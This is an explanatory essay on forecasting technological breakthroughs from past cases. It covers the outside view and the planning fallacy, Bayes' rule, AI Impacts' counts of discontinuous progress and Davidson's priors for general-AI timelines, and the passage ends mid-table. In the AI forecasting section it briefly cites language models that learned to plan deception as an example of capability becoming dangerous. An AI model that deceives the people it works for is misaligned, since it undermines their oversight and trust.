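# Base rates, accidental discoveries and the forecasting of technological breakthroughs

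## What it means to judge a breakthrough by past cases

A technological breakthrough is an advance that makes possible something important that was not possible before, whether or not it comes suddenly. One way to forecast a breakthrough is to study the technology itself, including the physics, the remaining obstacles, and the people and money at work on it. Another is to look at technologies that were once at a similar point and count how many of them arrived, and after how long. Most of the difficulty with this second approach is in deciding which cases to count.

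Suppose a laboratory reports a promising new material, such as a lighter alloy for jet engines. How likely is it to lead to a usable product within ten years?

An engineer who answers from the details might start with a sample that has the right strength at the right temperature, then estimate three years to make it in quantity, two for certification and another two to fit it into a customer's engine. That adds up to seven years, so a product within ten would look likely.

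The history of engine materials is less encouraging. Researchers at the engine maker Pratt and Whitney had made turbine blades from a single metal crystal by the end of the 1960s, according to the National Academies' *Materials Development and Commercialization Process*, but the blades did not reach the market until 1982. An earlier, related type of blade had failed a military test, and the company needed five more years of research to fix the metallurgy. Research on titanium aluminides, alloys about half the weight of the usual nickel ones, began in 1956, and more than forty years later engine designers had still not adopted them.

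To judge by past cases, a forecaster needs more than two stories. They need a list of promising reports compiled without regard to how they turned out, and no such list seems to exist for materials. The US standards institute's *Quantitative Benchmark for Time to Market (QBTM) for New Materials Innovation* (NIST, 2016) found no consistent method even for measuring how long materials take to reach the market. The National Academies add that most case studies start from a success and trace it backwards. This produces a selection effect, a distortion that arises when cases are included for a reason connected with their outcome.

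Medicine has better lists of past cases. Ioannidis (2006), in *Evolution and Translation of Research Findings*, describes 101 articles published in leading basic-science journals between 1979 and 1983 that clearly promised a major treatment or preventive measure. By 2003, 27 of the 101 technologies had reached a randomized trial, a test in which chance decides who gets the treatment. Five were in licensed use when he wrote, and one was in wide use. Ineichen, Furrer and colleagues (2024), in *Analysis of animal-to-human translation shows that only 5% of animal-tested therapeutic interventions*, looked at 281 therapies at least ten years after the first animal study. Half had reached a human study, 40% a randomized trial and 5% regulatory approval.

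In both records, the share that became usable was about one in twenty. An alloy needs no clinical trial, so its chances may be better. Doubling the figure to 10% is a generous guess, but it is still far below the engineer's "likely".

A *base rate* is how often an outcome occurs in a stated group of cases, called the *reference class*, before the forecaster considers anything particular to the present case. An *outside view* is a forecast from the record of similar cases, while an *inside view* is a forecast from the causes and details of the case itself, like the engineer's seven years. A base rate means little without a stated reference class. Among the therapies in Ineichen and colleagues, regulators had approved none of the 16 for mental health disorders and three of the 15 for cancer. One or two more approvals would change these rates substantially, as is usual with narrow classes, because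 the groups are so small.

### Kahneman, Tversky and the curriculum

The vocabulary goes back to the psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky. In one experiment, reported in *On the Psychology of Prediction* (1973), they told 85 people that a set of personality sketches described 30 engineers and 70 lawyers, and told another 86 that it described 70 engineers and 30 lawyers. Everyone then read the same five sketches and estimated the chance that each man was an engineer.

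The share of engineers should have mattered a great deal, but the average estimate rose only from 50% in the group with few engineers to 55% in the group with many. One sketch, of a man called Dick, contained no hint of his profession, and the median answer to it was 50% in both groups. People answered 30% and 70% only when they had no sketch. So they knew the base rate and could use it, but they ignored it when given a description, even an uninformative one.

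Four years later, in *Intuitive Prediction*, a report for the US Department of Defense, Kahneman and Tversky (1977) applied the point to plans. They argued that people tend to underestimate how long a project will take because they neglect the record of similar projects, and they called this error the planning fallacy. A building opens on time only if the materials arrive, nobody strikes and the weather holds. Each setback is unlikely, but the chance of at least one can be high. If a plan has ten independent steps and each has a 90% chance of going well, the whole plan has about a 35% chance of going well.

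*Beware the 'inside view'* gives an example from Kahneman's own experience. In the 1970s he assembled a team to write a textbook on judgment and decision making for Israeli high schools. After about a year he asked each member to write down privately how long a finished draft would take. The answers, including that of Seymour Fox, the team's curriculum expert, ranged from one and a half to two and a half years. Kahneman then asked Fox how other teams had fared from the same stage. Fox said that about 40% never finished, and those he could recall finishing had taken seven to ten years. He also ranked Kahneman's team slightly below average.

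The team carried on and finished the book eight years later, after the ministry had lost interest. An earlier account in Kahneman and Lovallo's *Timid Choices and Bold Forecasts* (1993), quoted in the forum post *Kahneman's Planning Anecdote*, adds that the team stopped talking about Fox's figures, though nobody disputed their relevance.

Kahneman calls the close match in this story a fluke, concedes that Fox's informal survey fell short of scientific evidence, and does not treat the story as proof that the outside view works. He defends the method on more general grounds, saying that a well-chosen class shows roughly where the answer lies and the forecaster then adjusts for what is special about the case. Project planners have since turned this into a procedure called "reference class forecasting", and in 2005 the American Planning Association encouraged its use alongside traditional methods,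 as *From Nobel Prize to project management* recounts.

In 1977 Kahneman and Tversky gave examples of problems so nearly unique that past cases offer little help, and one was predicting when a medical breakthrough, an effective cure for leukemia, would arrive. They suggested a partial solution, which is to compare a different quantity. Even when the costs of two novel products can't be compared, the percentages by which the projects went over budget may be comparable.

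### How a base rate combines with evidence

Adjusting for the special features of a case needs a rule, and the 1973 paper uses the standard one, Bayes' rule, in terms of odds. Odds compare the chance that something happens with the chance that it doesn't, so a probability of 10% is odds of 1 to 9. The rule is:

posterior odds = prior odds × likelihood ratio

The prior odds are the forecaster's odds that the technology will succeed before seeing the evidence, and the posterior odds are the odds after seeing it. The likelihood ratio is the probability of seeing the evidence if the technology will succeed, divided by the probability of seeing it if the technology will fail.

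The alloy's prior was 10%, or odds of 1 to 9. If a manufacturer now pays for a pilot production line, and this is five times as likely for a material that will succeed as for one that will not, the posterior odds are 1/9 × 5 = 5/9. That is a probability of 5/14, or about 36%.

Counting cases gives the same answer. Of 100 such alloys, 10 will succeed and 90 will fail. If manufacturers build pilot lines for half of the successes and a tenth of the failures, 5 successes and 9 failures will have pilot lines. So 5 of the 14 alloys with a pilot line succeed.

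The evidence has more than tripled the probability of success, but failure is still more likely. A forecaster who ignored the record and started from 50% would have reached 83% on the same evidence. By the same rule, evidence five times more likely under failure than under success would lower the probability from 10% to about 2%.

In July 2023 two Korean scientists and their colleagues claimed that LK-99, a modified form of lead apatite, conducted electricity without resistance at room temperature and ordinary pressure. On the forecasting site Metaculus, 417 people put the chance at 10% in answer to the question *Will the first independent replication attempt confirm the discovery...*. The first attempt did not confirm the discovery, and by mid-August independent researchers had found no evidence of the effect, as Harris (2023) reported in *‘Room-temperature superconductor’ LK-99 fails replication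 tests*. Some betting markets had given higher odds. *Mantic Monday 8/28/23* (2023), a post on the blog Astral Codex Ten, attributes this to people who wanted to bet on an exciting thing being true, though it notes that Metaculus seems to have asked a stricter question.

The likelihood ratio is often the least reliable number in the calculation because somebody has guessed it. The figures in Ioannidis make it possible to estimate the ratio from data, which is rare. Nineteen of his 101 technologies had at least one positive randomized trial, and five of those nineteen were in licensed use. So a positive trial occurred in all five of the licensed technologies and in 14 of the other 96, a ratio of about 7. A positive trial therefore raises the chance of a licence from 5% to 26%. The ratio is rough because it is based on only five successes, but most of the technologies with a positive trial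 were still not in licensed use.

A forecaster can also count the same evidence twice, by raising the 5% because a new report sounds as promising as those 101 articles. The articles were in the class because they reported striking promise, so the 5% already takes that into account.

A prior need not be a base rate, either. Kahneman and Tversky point out that base rates are defined by the type of data they are, while a prior is defined by when it arrives relative to other information. The alloy's 10% is a prior that combines a base rate from another field with a guess.

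For quantities such as sales or years, the same report proposes a different correction, which moves the expert's estimate toward the class average, and moves it further the less predictable the outcome is. Suppose an editor expects a book to sell 12,000 copies, books of its kind average 4,000, and the correlation between such forecasts and actual sales is 0.6. The corrected estimate is 4,000 + 0.6 × (12,000 − 4,000) = 8,800. If the forecasts had no predictive value, the correlation would be zero and the best estimate would be the class average. Kahneman and Tversky cautioned that nobody had yet evaluated the procedure systematically.

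### Whether, when, by a jump, by accident

"Is this technology close to a breakthrough?" runs together at least four questions:

- whether anyone will reach the goal at all;
- when they will reach it;
- whether progress will jump, so that a single advance puts some measure of progress well above its past trend;
- whether the decisive step will be an accident, meaning that its discoverer was looking for something else or got there through an unplanned event.

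Answering one of these questions can leave the others open. According to the National Academies, electronics engineers knew for more than thirty years that copper wiring would make chips faster, but IBM didn't announce chips with it until 1997. An engineer in the 1960s could have correctly predicted that chips would use copper but been wrong by decades about when.

Planned research can also produce jumps. The Manhattan Project was highly planned, and in 1945 it produced bombs with thousands of times the explosive energy of conventional bombs of the same weight. By contrast, UC Santa Barbara's *The Next Breakthrough Material is Being Created Now* (2022) lists the buckyball, a hollow cage of sixty carbon atoms, among serendipitous finds. Its discoverers won a Nobel Prize, but by 2022 it had not led directly to any large-scale commercial use.

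Each question has a different denominator, which is the full set of cases a forecaster has to divide by. For *whether*, the denominator is every effort that pursued the goal, including abandoned ones. Fox's 40% failure rate is an answer of this kind.

His figure of seven to ten years describes only the teams that finished. The drug figures have the same limitation. Ineichen and colleagues give a median of ten years from first animal study to approval, but that median covers only the few therapies that won approval and leaves out the great majority that never reached patients. For the whole set, they could not estimate a median time even to a first human study, because fewer than half of the therapies had got that far.

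Asking when a breakthrough will happen also requires choosing a date to count from. German chemists first made hybrid perovskites, a family of crystals, out of curiosity in 1978, and the work that led to their use in solar cells came in 2009. The wait was 31 years counting from the first synthesis, but far shorter counting from when someone first thought of using them in a solar cell.

The denominator for *jumps* is all the technologies whose progress people have measured over a long period, including those that improved smoothly. A list of famous leaps, however long, has no denominator, so calculating a rate requires a systematic count of trends.

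Accidents need the most care, because the share of breakthroughs that began by accident is easily confused with the share of accidents that lead to a breakthrough. The second share could be tiny even if the first were large. A related confusion affects curiosity-driven research. In a review described by UC Santa Barbara, chemists found that the most common route to a breakthrough material was a new use for an existing compound, often one made with no application in mind. They conclude that funders should support such work. But the review starts from materials that turned out to be important, and a funder would also want to know how many compounds made out of curiosity were never put to use.

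### Why AI forecasters took up the method

General AI, meaning AI that can do virtually any cognitive task as well as a human, has no earlier instances to count. But past technologies offer a starting estimate that doesn't depend on a theory of intelligence, although forecasters disagree over which technologies are comparable. The practical reason to forecast is to prepare. CeSIA's *Forecasting*, a chapter of an AI safety textbook, points out that five years of warning would call for very different safety work than fifty.

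The chapter also warns that forecasters have tended to underestimate AI progress. On one benchmark, skilled forecasters expected a score of 57% by June 2022, but the actual score was 68%, which they had thought extremely unlikely. The curriculum team had overestimated its progress, so adding years to every estimate would have helped that team but not the AI forecasters.

CeSIA recommends averaging three to five similar cases to get a baseline. Its worked example estimates how quickly AI might move from safe to dangerous capabilities, based on language models that learned to plan deception, nuclear technology that went from peaceful to military use, and the gene-editing tool CRISPR. CeSIA suggests that these cases point to two to five years after the underlying technical breakthrough. Because all three technologies made the transition, the average can help estimate its timing but not its likelihood.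 Estimating the likelihood would require including technologies that looked as if they might become dangerous and never did.

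## How often technologies advance in sudden jumps

In 1826 the world's longest suspension-bridge span measured 176 metres. By 1929 the record had reached 564 metres, an average gain of about 3.8 metres a year. Two years later the George Washington Bridge opened in New York with a span of 1,067 metres. Korzekwa (2020), in *Description vs simulated prediction*, uses this bridge to illustrate a discontinuity, the technical term for a jump above the past trend. The size of a discontinuity is the number of years by which the advance came early:

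discontinuity = (new record − old record) ÷ past gain per year − years since the old record

The bridge added 503 metres, which would have taken a little over 133 years at the old pace. Two years had passed since the previous record, so the bridge came about 132 years early. Subtracting the time since the previous record matters for technologies that stagnate. If a record doesn't change for a century and then rises by exactly a century's growth at once, the formula gives zero.

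This calculation assumes that the record was growing in a straight line, by a fixed number of metres a year. If it was growing by a fixed percentage instead, the rate was about 1.1% a year and the same bridge came only about 54 years early. Korzekwa's colleagues at AI Impacts, a group that studies how AI might develop, used the straight line. Their *Historic trends in bridge span length* acknowledges that neither a straight line nor an exponential curve fits the record well, and that the sizes of the jumps depend on which is used. The George Washington Bridge was still a jump under each of the alternative straight lines they tried.

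A discontinuity is a jump in the historical record, and even one of this size doesn't have to surprise forecasters. According to Structure magazine's *Othmar Ammann's George Washington Bridge, NYC*, the engineer Othmar Ammann designed the bridge in 1924, and the US War Department approved a centre span of about 3,500 feet, which is the length he built. Anyone who followed the project could have forecast the jump years ahead.

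### Counting jumps in 38 trends

Estimating a base rate requires many cases, not just one bridge. AI Impacts' *Discontinuous progress investigation* (2015, last substantially revised in 2020) covers 38 trends in 21 areas, from ship size to deaths from syphilis.

AI Impacts' *Methodology for discontinuous progress investigation* explains that the researchers chose these trends from about ninety suggestions of technologies that might have jumped, rather than at random. To collect suggestions, they asked on Facebook and Quora, offered a bounty, and searched Google's images for abrupt graphs. They then looked for measures with usable data and passed over ones nobody cares about. This strongly biases the sample toward jumps, so the researchers describe their results as a loose upper bound on how often similar trends jump. They may still have missed some jumps, because they examined some trends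 only for limited periods.

For each new data point, the researchers extended the earlier trend either as a straight line or as constant percentage growth, and did not search for better-fitting curves. They counted a point more than ten years ahead of the trend as a discontinuity, and one more than a hundred years ahead as a "large" discontinuity. They called a jump "robust" if a researcher judged, without a statistical calculation, that it clearly departed from an established trend. A point far from a line through three scattered observations may be early by the formula but is not very remarkable.

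| Kind of jump | Jumps found | Trends with at least one |
|---|---|---|
| Over 10 years | 88 | 20 of 38 (53%) |
| Over 100 years | 39 | 15 of 38 (39%) |
| Over 10 years and robust | 20 | 16 of 38 (42%) |
| Over 100 years and robust | 14 | 12 of 38 (32%) |

Ten events account for the 14 jumps in the last row, because one event can break several records. For example, the first non-stop transatlantic flight counts as two jumps, one in passenger speed and one in the speed of military cargo.

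| Event | Measure | Years early |
|---|---|---|
| Pyramid of Djoser, about 2650 BC | Height of structures (three versions) | Over 1,000 |
| Steamship *Great Eastern*, 1858 | Ship size (two versions) | About 400 |
| First transatlantic telegraph, 1858 | Speed of a short message | 2,085 |
| Second transatlantic telegraph, 1866 | Speed of a short message | 1,335 |
| Paris Gun, 1918 | Altitude reached | 227 |
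| Non-stop transatlantic flight, 1919 | Crossing speed (passengers and military cargo) | 351 |
| George Washington Bridge, 1931 | Bridge span | 132 |
| Nuclear weapons, 1945 | Explosive energy by weight | About 7,000 |
| Intercontinental missile, 1957 | Crossing speed (military cargo) | About 500 |
| The superconductor YBCO, 1987 | Warmest superconducting temperature | 140 |

In *Discontinuous progress in history*, Grace (2020), one of the study's main authors, writes that she expects the data still contain many small errors, but would be surprised if the list of ten gained or lost more than three entries.

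The count of smaller jumps is less stable. AI Impacts' *Likelihood of discontinuous progress around the development of AGI*, which describes an earlier stage of the work, reports that the group had verified only about five jumps of more than ten years and considered them rare. The group later attributed such jumps to 63 events. Grace credits the increase to people sending in better suggestions and to a more systematic method, which picked up many jumps that do not look remarkable to the naked eye.

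### From a count to a rate

On average, a trend in the study had 0.001 large robust discontinuities per year, which implies about a 1% chance of one in a decade.

That average gives every trend equal weight, however long it is, because AI Impacts calculated the jumps per year within each trend and then took the mean across trends. The pooled rate, which is the total number of jumps divided by the total number of years, is very different. Suppose one trend covers 100 years and contains one jump, while another covers 9,900 years and contains none. The mean of the two rates is 0.5% a year, but the pooled rate is one jump in 10,000 years, or 0.01% a year. In the data, the pooled rate is about 0.02% a year, even with jumps of every size included, because some records begin with thousands of years about which historians know very little.

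Those early millennia are mostly unhelpful for forecasting a modern technology. Every event on the list except the pyramid happened after 1800, and these nine events produced 11 of the 14 large robust jumps. If all 38 trends had run from 1800 to 2018, they would contain about 8,300 years of data, and 11 jumps would be a rate of 0.13% a year. Many of the trends are shorter than that, so the modern rate in this sample must be somewhat higher. The rate doesn't seem to be rising, though, as Grace notes that seven of the nine robust events since 1900, including jumps of 10 to 100 years, happened by 1960.

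Rare jumps can account for a fair amount of progress. Large robust discontinuities made up only 1.4% of new data points but contributed, on average, 14% of a trend's total progress. Few individual trends are close to that average, because these discontinuities contributed nothing in 26 trends and about 38% in the other 12.

### Why the choice of measure matters

Whether a technology shows a sudden jump often depends on which of its qualities is measured. AI Impacts separated *features* from *performance* measures. Features, such as the size of a ship, are desirable but not the main purpose of the work. Performance measures, such as the amount of cotton one worker can clean in a day, come close to that purpose. The 16 trends in product features averaged 4.6 discontinuities each. The six trends in product performance averaged 0.3, and none of those discontinuities represented more than a century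 of progress.

The gap is large, but six trends is a small sample, and some of the 16 overlap heavily. For instance, four of them track the heights of structures and buildings. Poor data may also hide jumps in qualities that are harder to measure.

Even so, there is good reason to expect such a gap, because an engineer can push one feature very far by giving up others. The *Great Eastern* weighed about five times as much as any earlier ship. Its owners never filled its cargo holds and ran it at a loss for years before selling it, and about forty years passed before anyone built a larger ship. The Paris Gun, which Germany used to shell Paris from 75 miles away, sent its shells 25 miles into the air. It was inaccurate, fired small payloads and wore out its barrels quickly. Grace suggests that a gun with such a range may have been feasible for some time, but that nobody had thought it worth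 building until Germany wanted to frighten Parisians. If so, the altitude record jumped because what people wanted from a gun had changed.

For a 140-character message, the first transatlantic telegraph cable brought a jump in delivery speed equal to more than two thousand years of progress at the earlier rate. But the cable took 16 hours to transmit 98 words, so a message of more than about 1,400 words would have arrived sooner by ship. AI Impacts tracked total transatlantic cable capacity from 1956 to 2018 and found no jump of ten years or more.

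The assumed shape of the past trend can matter as much as the measure. The *Great Eastern* came about 400 years early if ship sizes were growing in a straight line or by a constant percentage. However, the researchers used Royal Navy battleships as a stand-in for all ships, and the size of those battleships followed something closer to a hyperbola, a curve that rises without limit as it approaches a particular date. Against that curve, the *Great Eastern* was only 11 or 13 years early.

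Some famous inventions produced no clear jump on the measures that AI Impacts tried. Penicillin did not produce one in American syphilis deaths, and neither of the study's two AI trends, in chess and image recognition, contained one. Shortly after the printing press appeared, Western European book production went from doubling every 104 years to doubling every 43 years, but the data are too sparse and noisy to confirm an immediate jump.

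Sharp changes in growth rate often accompany jumps. Grace found such changes in 15 of the 38 trends, and in 14 of those 15, at least one coincided with a discontinuity. When the Fairey Delta 2 aircraft broke the airspeed record in 1956, its speed was 19 years ahead of the previous trend, and the average yearly gain in the record rose from 16 to 129 miles per hour. Grace infers that a jump makes further fast progress more likely, although she calls this a quick observation that needs checking.

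Part of the pattern may come from the method. AI Impacts generally accepted a faster pace as the new trend only after two jumps in a row. A technology that switched to a much faster but steady pace would therefore show one or two discontinuities first, if its data points were far enough apart. Land speed records were close together, so no single record was ten years ahead of the long-run trend, even though the yearly gain rose from 1.8 to 164 miles per hour around the arrival of jet-propelled cars. Some jumps did not lead to lasting progress. Egyptian builders followed the Pyramid of Djoser with four taller ones in about a century, but then nobody built anything taller for nearly four thousand years.

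### Jumps that a trend-watcher could have foreseen

Several of the largest jumps came from two technologies that were each improving gradually. Ships held the record for the fastest Atlantic crossing until 1919. The Wright brothers' 1903 aeroplane had a top speed of about 30 miles per hour, roughly the average speed of the fastest liners in 1909. If it could have crossed the ocean at that speed, it would have been about six years ahead of the ships, too little for Grace to count as a discontinuity.

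Early aeroplanes flew only hundreds of feet, and a non-stop Atlantic crossing required about 1,600 miles. So for sixteen years aeroplanes became faster without affecting the speed record for crossing the Atlantic. When John Alcock and Arthur Brown made the crossing in a modified bomber, they averaged 106 knots, around four times the speed of the best liner, and the record reflected sixteen years of improvement in aeroplanes all at once.

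The jump required the newer technology to be improving faster than the old one and to pass a threshold on some other quality, in this case range, before its speed mattered. Both conditions were visible beforehand. The *Daily Mail* had offered a large prize for the flight before the First World War interrupted the competition, so at least some people thought a crossing was within reach.

The threshold for an intercontinental ballistic missile itself required a jump. A ballistic missile is unpowered for most of its flight, so its range depends on its speed. Ignoring air resistance and the Earth's curvature, a projectile launched at 45 degrees with speed *v* travels *v*²/*g*, where *g* is the acceleration due to gravity.

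The fastest aircraft in the earlier record, from 1945, had crossed the Atlantic at 288 knots. According to AI Impacts' *Historic trends in long-range military payload delivery*, the first missile would have been less than a century ahead of the trend only if its horizontal speed had been below 2,314 knots. A missile launched at 45 degrees with that horizontal speed would leave the ground at about 1,680 metres per second and travel about 290 kilometres (the launch speed squared, divided by 9.8), not nearly far enough to cross an ocean. Grace estimates that the shortest Atlantic crossing requires a horizontal speed of about 7,000 knots. The Soviet R-7, first tested successfully in 1957, probably averaged about 10,000 knots, which put it some 500 years ahead of the trend.

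If aircraft had improved as quickly as rockets, there would have been no jump. But a forecaster in the early 1950s who saw rocket speeds rising faster than aircraft speeds could have concluded that the transatlantic record would jump once rockets could make the crossing. This is easier to see in hindsight, since the forecaster would also have had to pick rockets out of all the technologies that might overtake aircraft. Grace leaves open how common the pattern is. Four of the ten events on the list (the two telegraph cables, the flight and the missile) involved crossing the Atlantic, so technologies with too short a range didn't count.

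### A sample that nobody chose for its jumps

The forecaster Nuño Sempere tried to remove the selection effect in the AI Impacts count. In 2020 he took 50 technologies from a Wikipedia list of articles on the history of technology, whose editors presumably weren't thinking about discontinuities. He read about each one, mostly on Wikipedia, and judged whether it had ever jumped. He thought 19 had, 13 might have and 18 probably had not. He rated the jumps in 12 technologies, or 24% of the 50, as "big": aviation, nuclear weapons, petroleum, printing, spaceflight, rockets, aluminium production, radar, radio, the automobile, transistors and PCR, a technique for copying DNA.

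This sample is less biased towards jumps, but the measurements are far looser. Sempere (2020), in *Added techprior database*, gives a reason for each verdict, but applies different criteria. He counts aluminium as a jump because new processes made it cheap, radar because wartime development was extremely fast, and cars because Ford sped up production. He lists transistors among the big jumps, although his verdict on whether they jumped at all begins with "Maybe". He also includes perpetual motion machines, which he counts as not having jumped because none of them work. In the entries for chromatography and bladed weapons, he remarks that he hardly knows the field.

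Sempere suspected that his interest in discontinuities might lead him to see too many. To compare his result with that of AI Impacts, he assumed that a third of his 12 big jumps would count as large and robust if someone studied them thoroughly. That leaves 4 technologies in 50, or 8%. He also thought the stricter standard was too strict, because it excludes jumps that probably happened but left poor data, such as the fall in book prices after the printing press.

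Sempere next estimated how long a big jump takes to arrive. For the big jumps other than printing, he counted the years from 1750, or from the beginning of the technology if that was later. The waits ranged from 13 to 163 years and averaged 88, or a chance of a little over 1% a year. This figure applies only to technologies that eventually have a big jump, and a forecaster can't know in advance which ones those are. It also depends on the starting date. When he counted from the first mention of each technology and included printing, the average wait was 1,055 years, or a chance of about 0.1% a year.

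### Filters and categories

Korzekwa replied that the two projects had measured different stages of the same filtering process. AI Impacts began with technologies that someone had proposed as discontinuous, did quick research to find the strong candidates, and only then collected data and applied its tests. Its 32% is the share of strong candidates that had a large robust jump. Sempere's 24% is closer to the share of all technologies that would become strong candidates. On this reading, the two figures should be multiplied, which gives about 8%, in line with Sempere's own discounted estimate.

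Korzekwa then looked at the eight technologies that both projects had examined. AI Impacts had found discontinuities in three, all large and robust. Without one case that Sempere himself was doubtful about, the rate is three in seven, or about 43%, so 32% might be too low. Sempere answered that eight cases are too few to settle this. If the true rate were 32%, the chance of exactly two discontinuities in eight cases would be 28%, and the chance of exactly three would be 27%.

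Korzekwa also noted that Sempere's categories vary widely in breadth. Robotics contains many separate technologies, while condoms are a single product. A broad category is more likely to contain a jump. If a field consists of ten technologies and each has an independent 5% chance of jumping, the chance that at least one does is 1 − 0.95¹⁰, or about 40%. The rate for single technologies could therefore be well below the rate for fields.

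Sempere tested this by sorting his list into broad and narrow categories. Big jumps were equally common in both, at 24% (5 of 21 broad categories and 7 of 29 narrow ones), but medium-sized jumps were more common in the broad categories, at 29% against 10%. With so few cases, and with one person judging both breadth and jump size, the test could easily have missed a real difference. Sempere also pointed out that breadth can make jumps less likely, since it takes more to improve all of aviation by 1% than to improve candle-making by 1%.

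### Can anything be made to look continuous?

Another commenter doubted that the exercise was useful, arguing that with enough archival work and hindsight, a researcher can find some measure on which almost any development was continuous. The commenter said that even coronavirus cases rose along a smooth curve, but that this is little comfort if a few specialists watched the number climb and everyone else had no idea what was coming. The commenter proposed asking whether the effects were sudden for other large groups and their decisions, for example whether European ships were a gradual development from the Aztecs' point of view.

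Sempere replied that he had not smoothed over jumps in this way. He still counted radar as a big jump, even though it improved over several versions during the Second World War, because it improved so quickly and badly hurt Germany's submarines. He added that if he had wrongly demoted some jumps, 24% would be a lower bound. That would be true only if all his mistakes were of that kind, and he had already suspected himself of wrongly counting some advances as jumps.

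The commenter's point applies more strongly to the AI Impacts figures. A technology can affect the world abruptly even when the measure changes smoothly, and a measure can jump without any important effect. The list of ten includes the *Great Eastern* but not the printing press, for example. One can also find a measure that jumps for almost any development, which is why AI Impacts excluded obscure measures. A forecaster can avoid both problems by choosing a measure before looking at the data, and by making sure it matters to the people who will have to respond.

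### Why the figures do not contradict each other

The estimates look inconsistent because they answer questions with different denominators.

| Figure | What it counts | Out of what | Over what period |
|---|---|---|---|
| 32% | At least one large robust jump | 38 trends chosen as likely to jump | All the years examined |
| 24% | A jump that one reader judged big | 50 technologies from a Wikipedia list | The technology's whole history |
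| 8% | The same, after an assumed discount for strictness | The same 50 technologies | The technology's whole history |
| 0.1% | Large robust jumps | An average trend among the 38 | One year |
| About 1% | A first big jump | Only technologies that had one | One year, counting from 1750 or later |

The yearly and lifetime figures differ mainly because small chances accumulate. At a constant 0.1% a year, the chance of at least one jump is about 1% after a decade, 10% after a century and 32% after about 385 years. Some of the trends are much longer than that and others much shorter, so this calculation shows only that both figures can be correct.

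Sempere also arrived at about 0.1% a year for an arbitrary technology, by rounding his 8% up to 10% and multiplying by 1%. The match with AI Impacts is weaker support than it looks, because the two projects coincidentally reached the same result from different inputs. For trends that had at least one large robust jump, AI Impacts found 0.2% a year, a fifth of Sempere's 1% for technologies that had a big one. Sempere's discount of one third is also very close to AI Impacts' 32%, so his estimate is not fully independent of theirs.

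For a single measure chosen in advance, a reasonable starting point is about a 0.1% chance per year, or 1% over ten years, of a jump of more than a century's worth of progress. Across ten unrelated measures, the chance that at least one will jump within the decade is nearly 10%. Someone who picks a measure after seeing it jump will find discontinuities far more often than 0.1% a year.

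## How often a field reaches the goal it set itself

Knowing how often technologies jump doesn't settle whether or when a field will reach a particular goal. AI researchers have aimed at general AI since 1956, when a conference at Dartmouth College launched the field. How likely were they to reach it by 2036, judging only by the record of ambitious research and their lack of success so far?

*Semi-informative priors over AI timelines* (Davidson, 2021), a report for the grant-maker Open Philanthropy (now Coefficient Giving), is the fullest attempt at an answer. Its estimate is 8%, with a range of 1% to 18%. Wynroe, Atkinson and Sevilla (2023) rated it the best outside-view model in their review of AI forecasts, without necessarily endorsing its conclusions.

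Davidson's general AI can be one program or several, but it must cost no more than a human doing the same work. He imagines a forecaster who went into isolation in 1956. Once a year, the forecaster learns how many researchers are working on AI, how much computing power they use, and whether general AI exists yet, but nothing else about what AI systems can do.

### Laplace's rule of succession

The mathematician Pierre-Simon Laplace asked how likely the sun is to rise tomorrow, given only that it has risen on each of the past N days. The observed frequency is 100%, but three sunrises in a row don't make a fourth certain. Laplace assumed that the daily chance is fixed but unknown, and that before any observations every value between 0 and 1 is equally likely. Bayes' rule then gives a chance of (N + 1)/(N + 2) for the next sunrise. This is the frequency the observer would get by adding two imaginary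 days to the record, one with a sunrise and one without.

Under the same rule, a field that has failed for N years has a 1/(N + 2) chance of succeeding in the next year. AI researchers had failed for 65 years by the end of 2020, counting both 1956 and 2020, so their chance for 2021 was 1/67. Their chance of succeeding at some point in the 16 years from 2021 to the end of 2036 was about 20%.

The rule's implications for 1956 look absurd. With no failures yet, the chance of success is 1/2 in the first year and 10/11, or 91%, within ten years. The answer also depends on the unit of time. If each month counts as a separate attempt, the ten-year chance rises to 99%, and if each attempt lasts two years, it falls to 83%.

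Davidson traces both problems to the 50% chance of success that Laplace's rule assigns to the first year. Ambitious research rarely succeeds that quickly, but the rule doesn't account for this, so only past failures lower the estimate. A forecaster who starts far too optimistic will still be too optimistic after 65 failures.

### Four inputs instead of one rule

Davidson keeps Laplace's method but lets the forecaster choose four inputs:

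- The *first-trial probability* is the chance of success in the first year, or other unit of effort, before any failure. Laplace's value is 1/2.
- The number of *virtual successes* is the number of imaginary successes the forecaster starts with. The more there are, the less each real failure changes the estimate. Laplace's value is 1.
- The *start date* is when failures begin to count as evidence. Davidson mostly uses 1956.
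- The *definition of a trial* is the unit of effort, such as a calendar year.

With a first-trial probability of 1/X and v virtual successes, the chance that the next trial succeeds after n failures is 1/(X + n/v). Suppose each trial is a year of work, the first-trial probability is 1/100, and the first 50 years fail. The chance of success in the next year is then 1/105 with ten virtual successes, 1/150 with one, and 1/600 with a tenth of one. Davidson considers the drop to 1/600 much too large, since 50 failures are not very surprising when the chance of success starts at 1/100 a year. He prefers between 0.5 and 1 virtual successes, and mostly uses 1.

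One virtual success also makes the arithmetic easy. The chance that the next year fails is (X + n − 1)/(X + n), the chance that the following year fails too is (X + n)/(X + n + 1), and so on. When these fractions are multiplied together, almost everything cancels, and the chance of success within m more years is:

m ÷ (X − 1 + n + m)

Davidson's preferred first-trial probability for general AI is about 1/300, which implies an even chance of success within the first 299 years of effort.

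| Starting point | X | Failed years (n) | Years left (m) | Chance by the end of 2036 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Laplace, end of 2020 | 2 | 65 | 16 | 16/82, about 20% |
| Davidson, end of 2020 | 300 | 65 | 16 | 16/380, about 4% |
| Davidson, end of 2026 | 300 | 71 | 10 | 10/380, about 2.6% |

The last row assumes that general AI has not arrived by the end of 2026. Yearly and cumulative chances are easy to mix up. Epoch AI's *Grokking “Semi-informative priors over AI timelines”* (2022), an illustrated guide to Davidson's report, gives his first-trial probability as 4%, but 4% is his estimate of the chance of general AI by 2036. A first-trial probability of 4% would make that chance about 15%.

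Most of the fall from 4% to 2.6% comes from having fewer years left. For a full 16 years from the end of 2026, the chance would still be about 4% (16/386). The fall does not depend on what AI systems learned to do between 2020 and 2026. It would be the same if progress had stopped in 2020, or if AI had taken over most office work but still fell short of the definition.

Past failures change a forecast much less if the forecaster expected the work to take a long time. With a first-trial probability of 1/1000, the chance of success within 16 years is 1.6% at the start and 1.5% after 65 failures. With Laplace's 1/2, the same failures lower that chance from 94% to 20%. Davidson concludes that decades without general AI give good reason to doubt very confident short-term forecasts, but little reason to put the chance of general AI by 2036 near 1%. Anyone with an estimate that low must have expected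 from the outset that the goal would take many centuries, or be relying on other evidence.

### The record behind the 1/300

The forecast depends almost entirely on the first-trial probability. Davidson sets it by comparing general AI with four reference classes, and he calls the argument from each class fairly weak.

| Reference class | Evidence | First-trial probability | Davidson's view of its relevance |
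|---|---|---|---|
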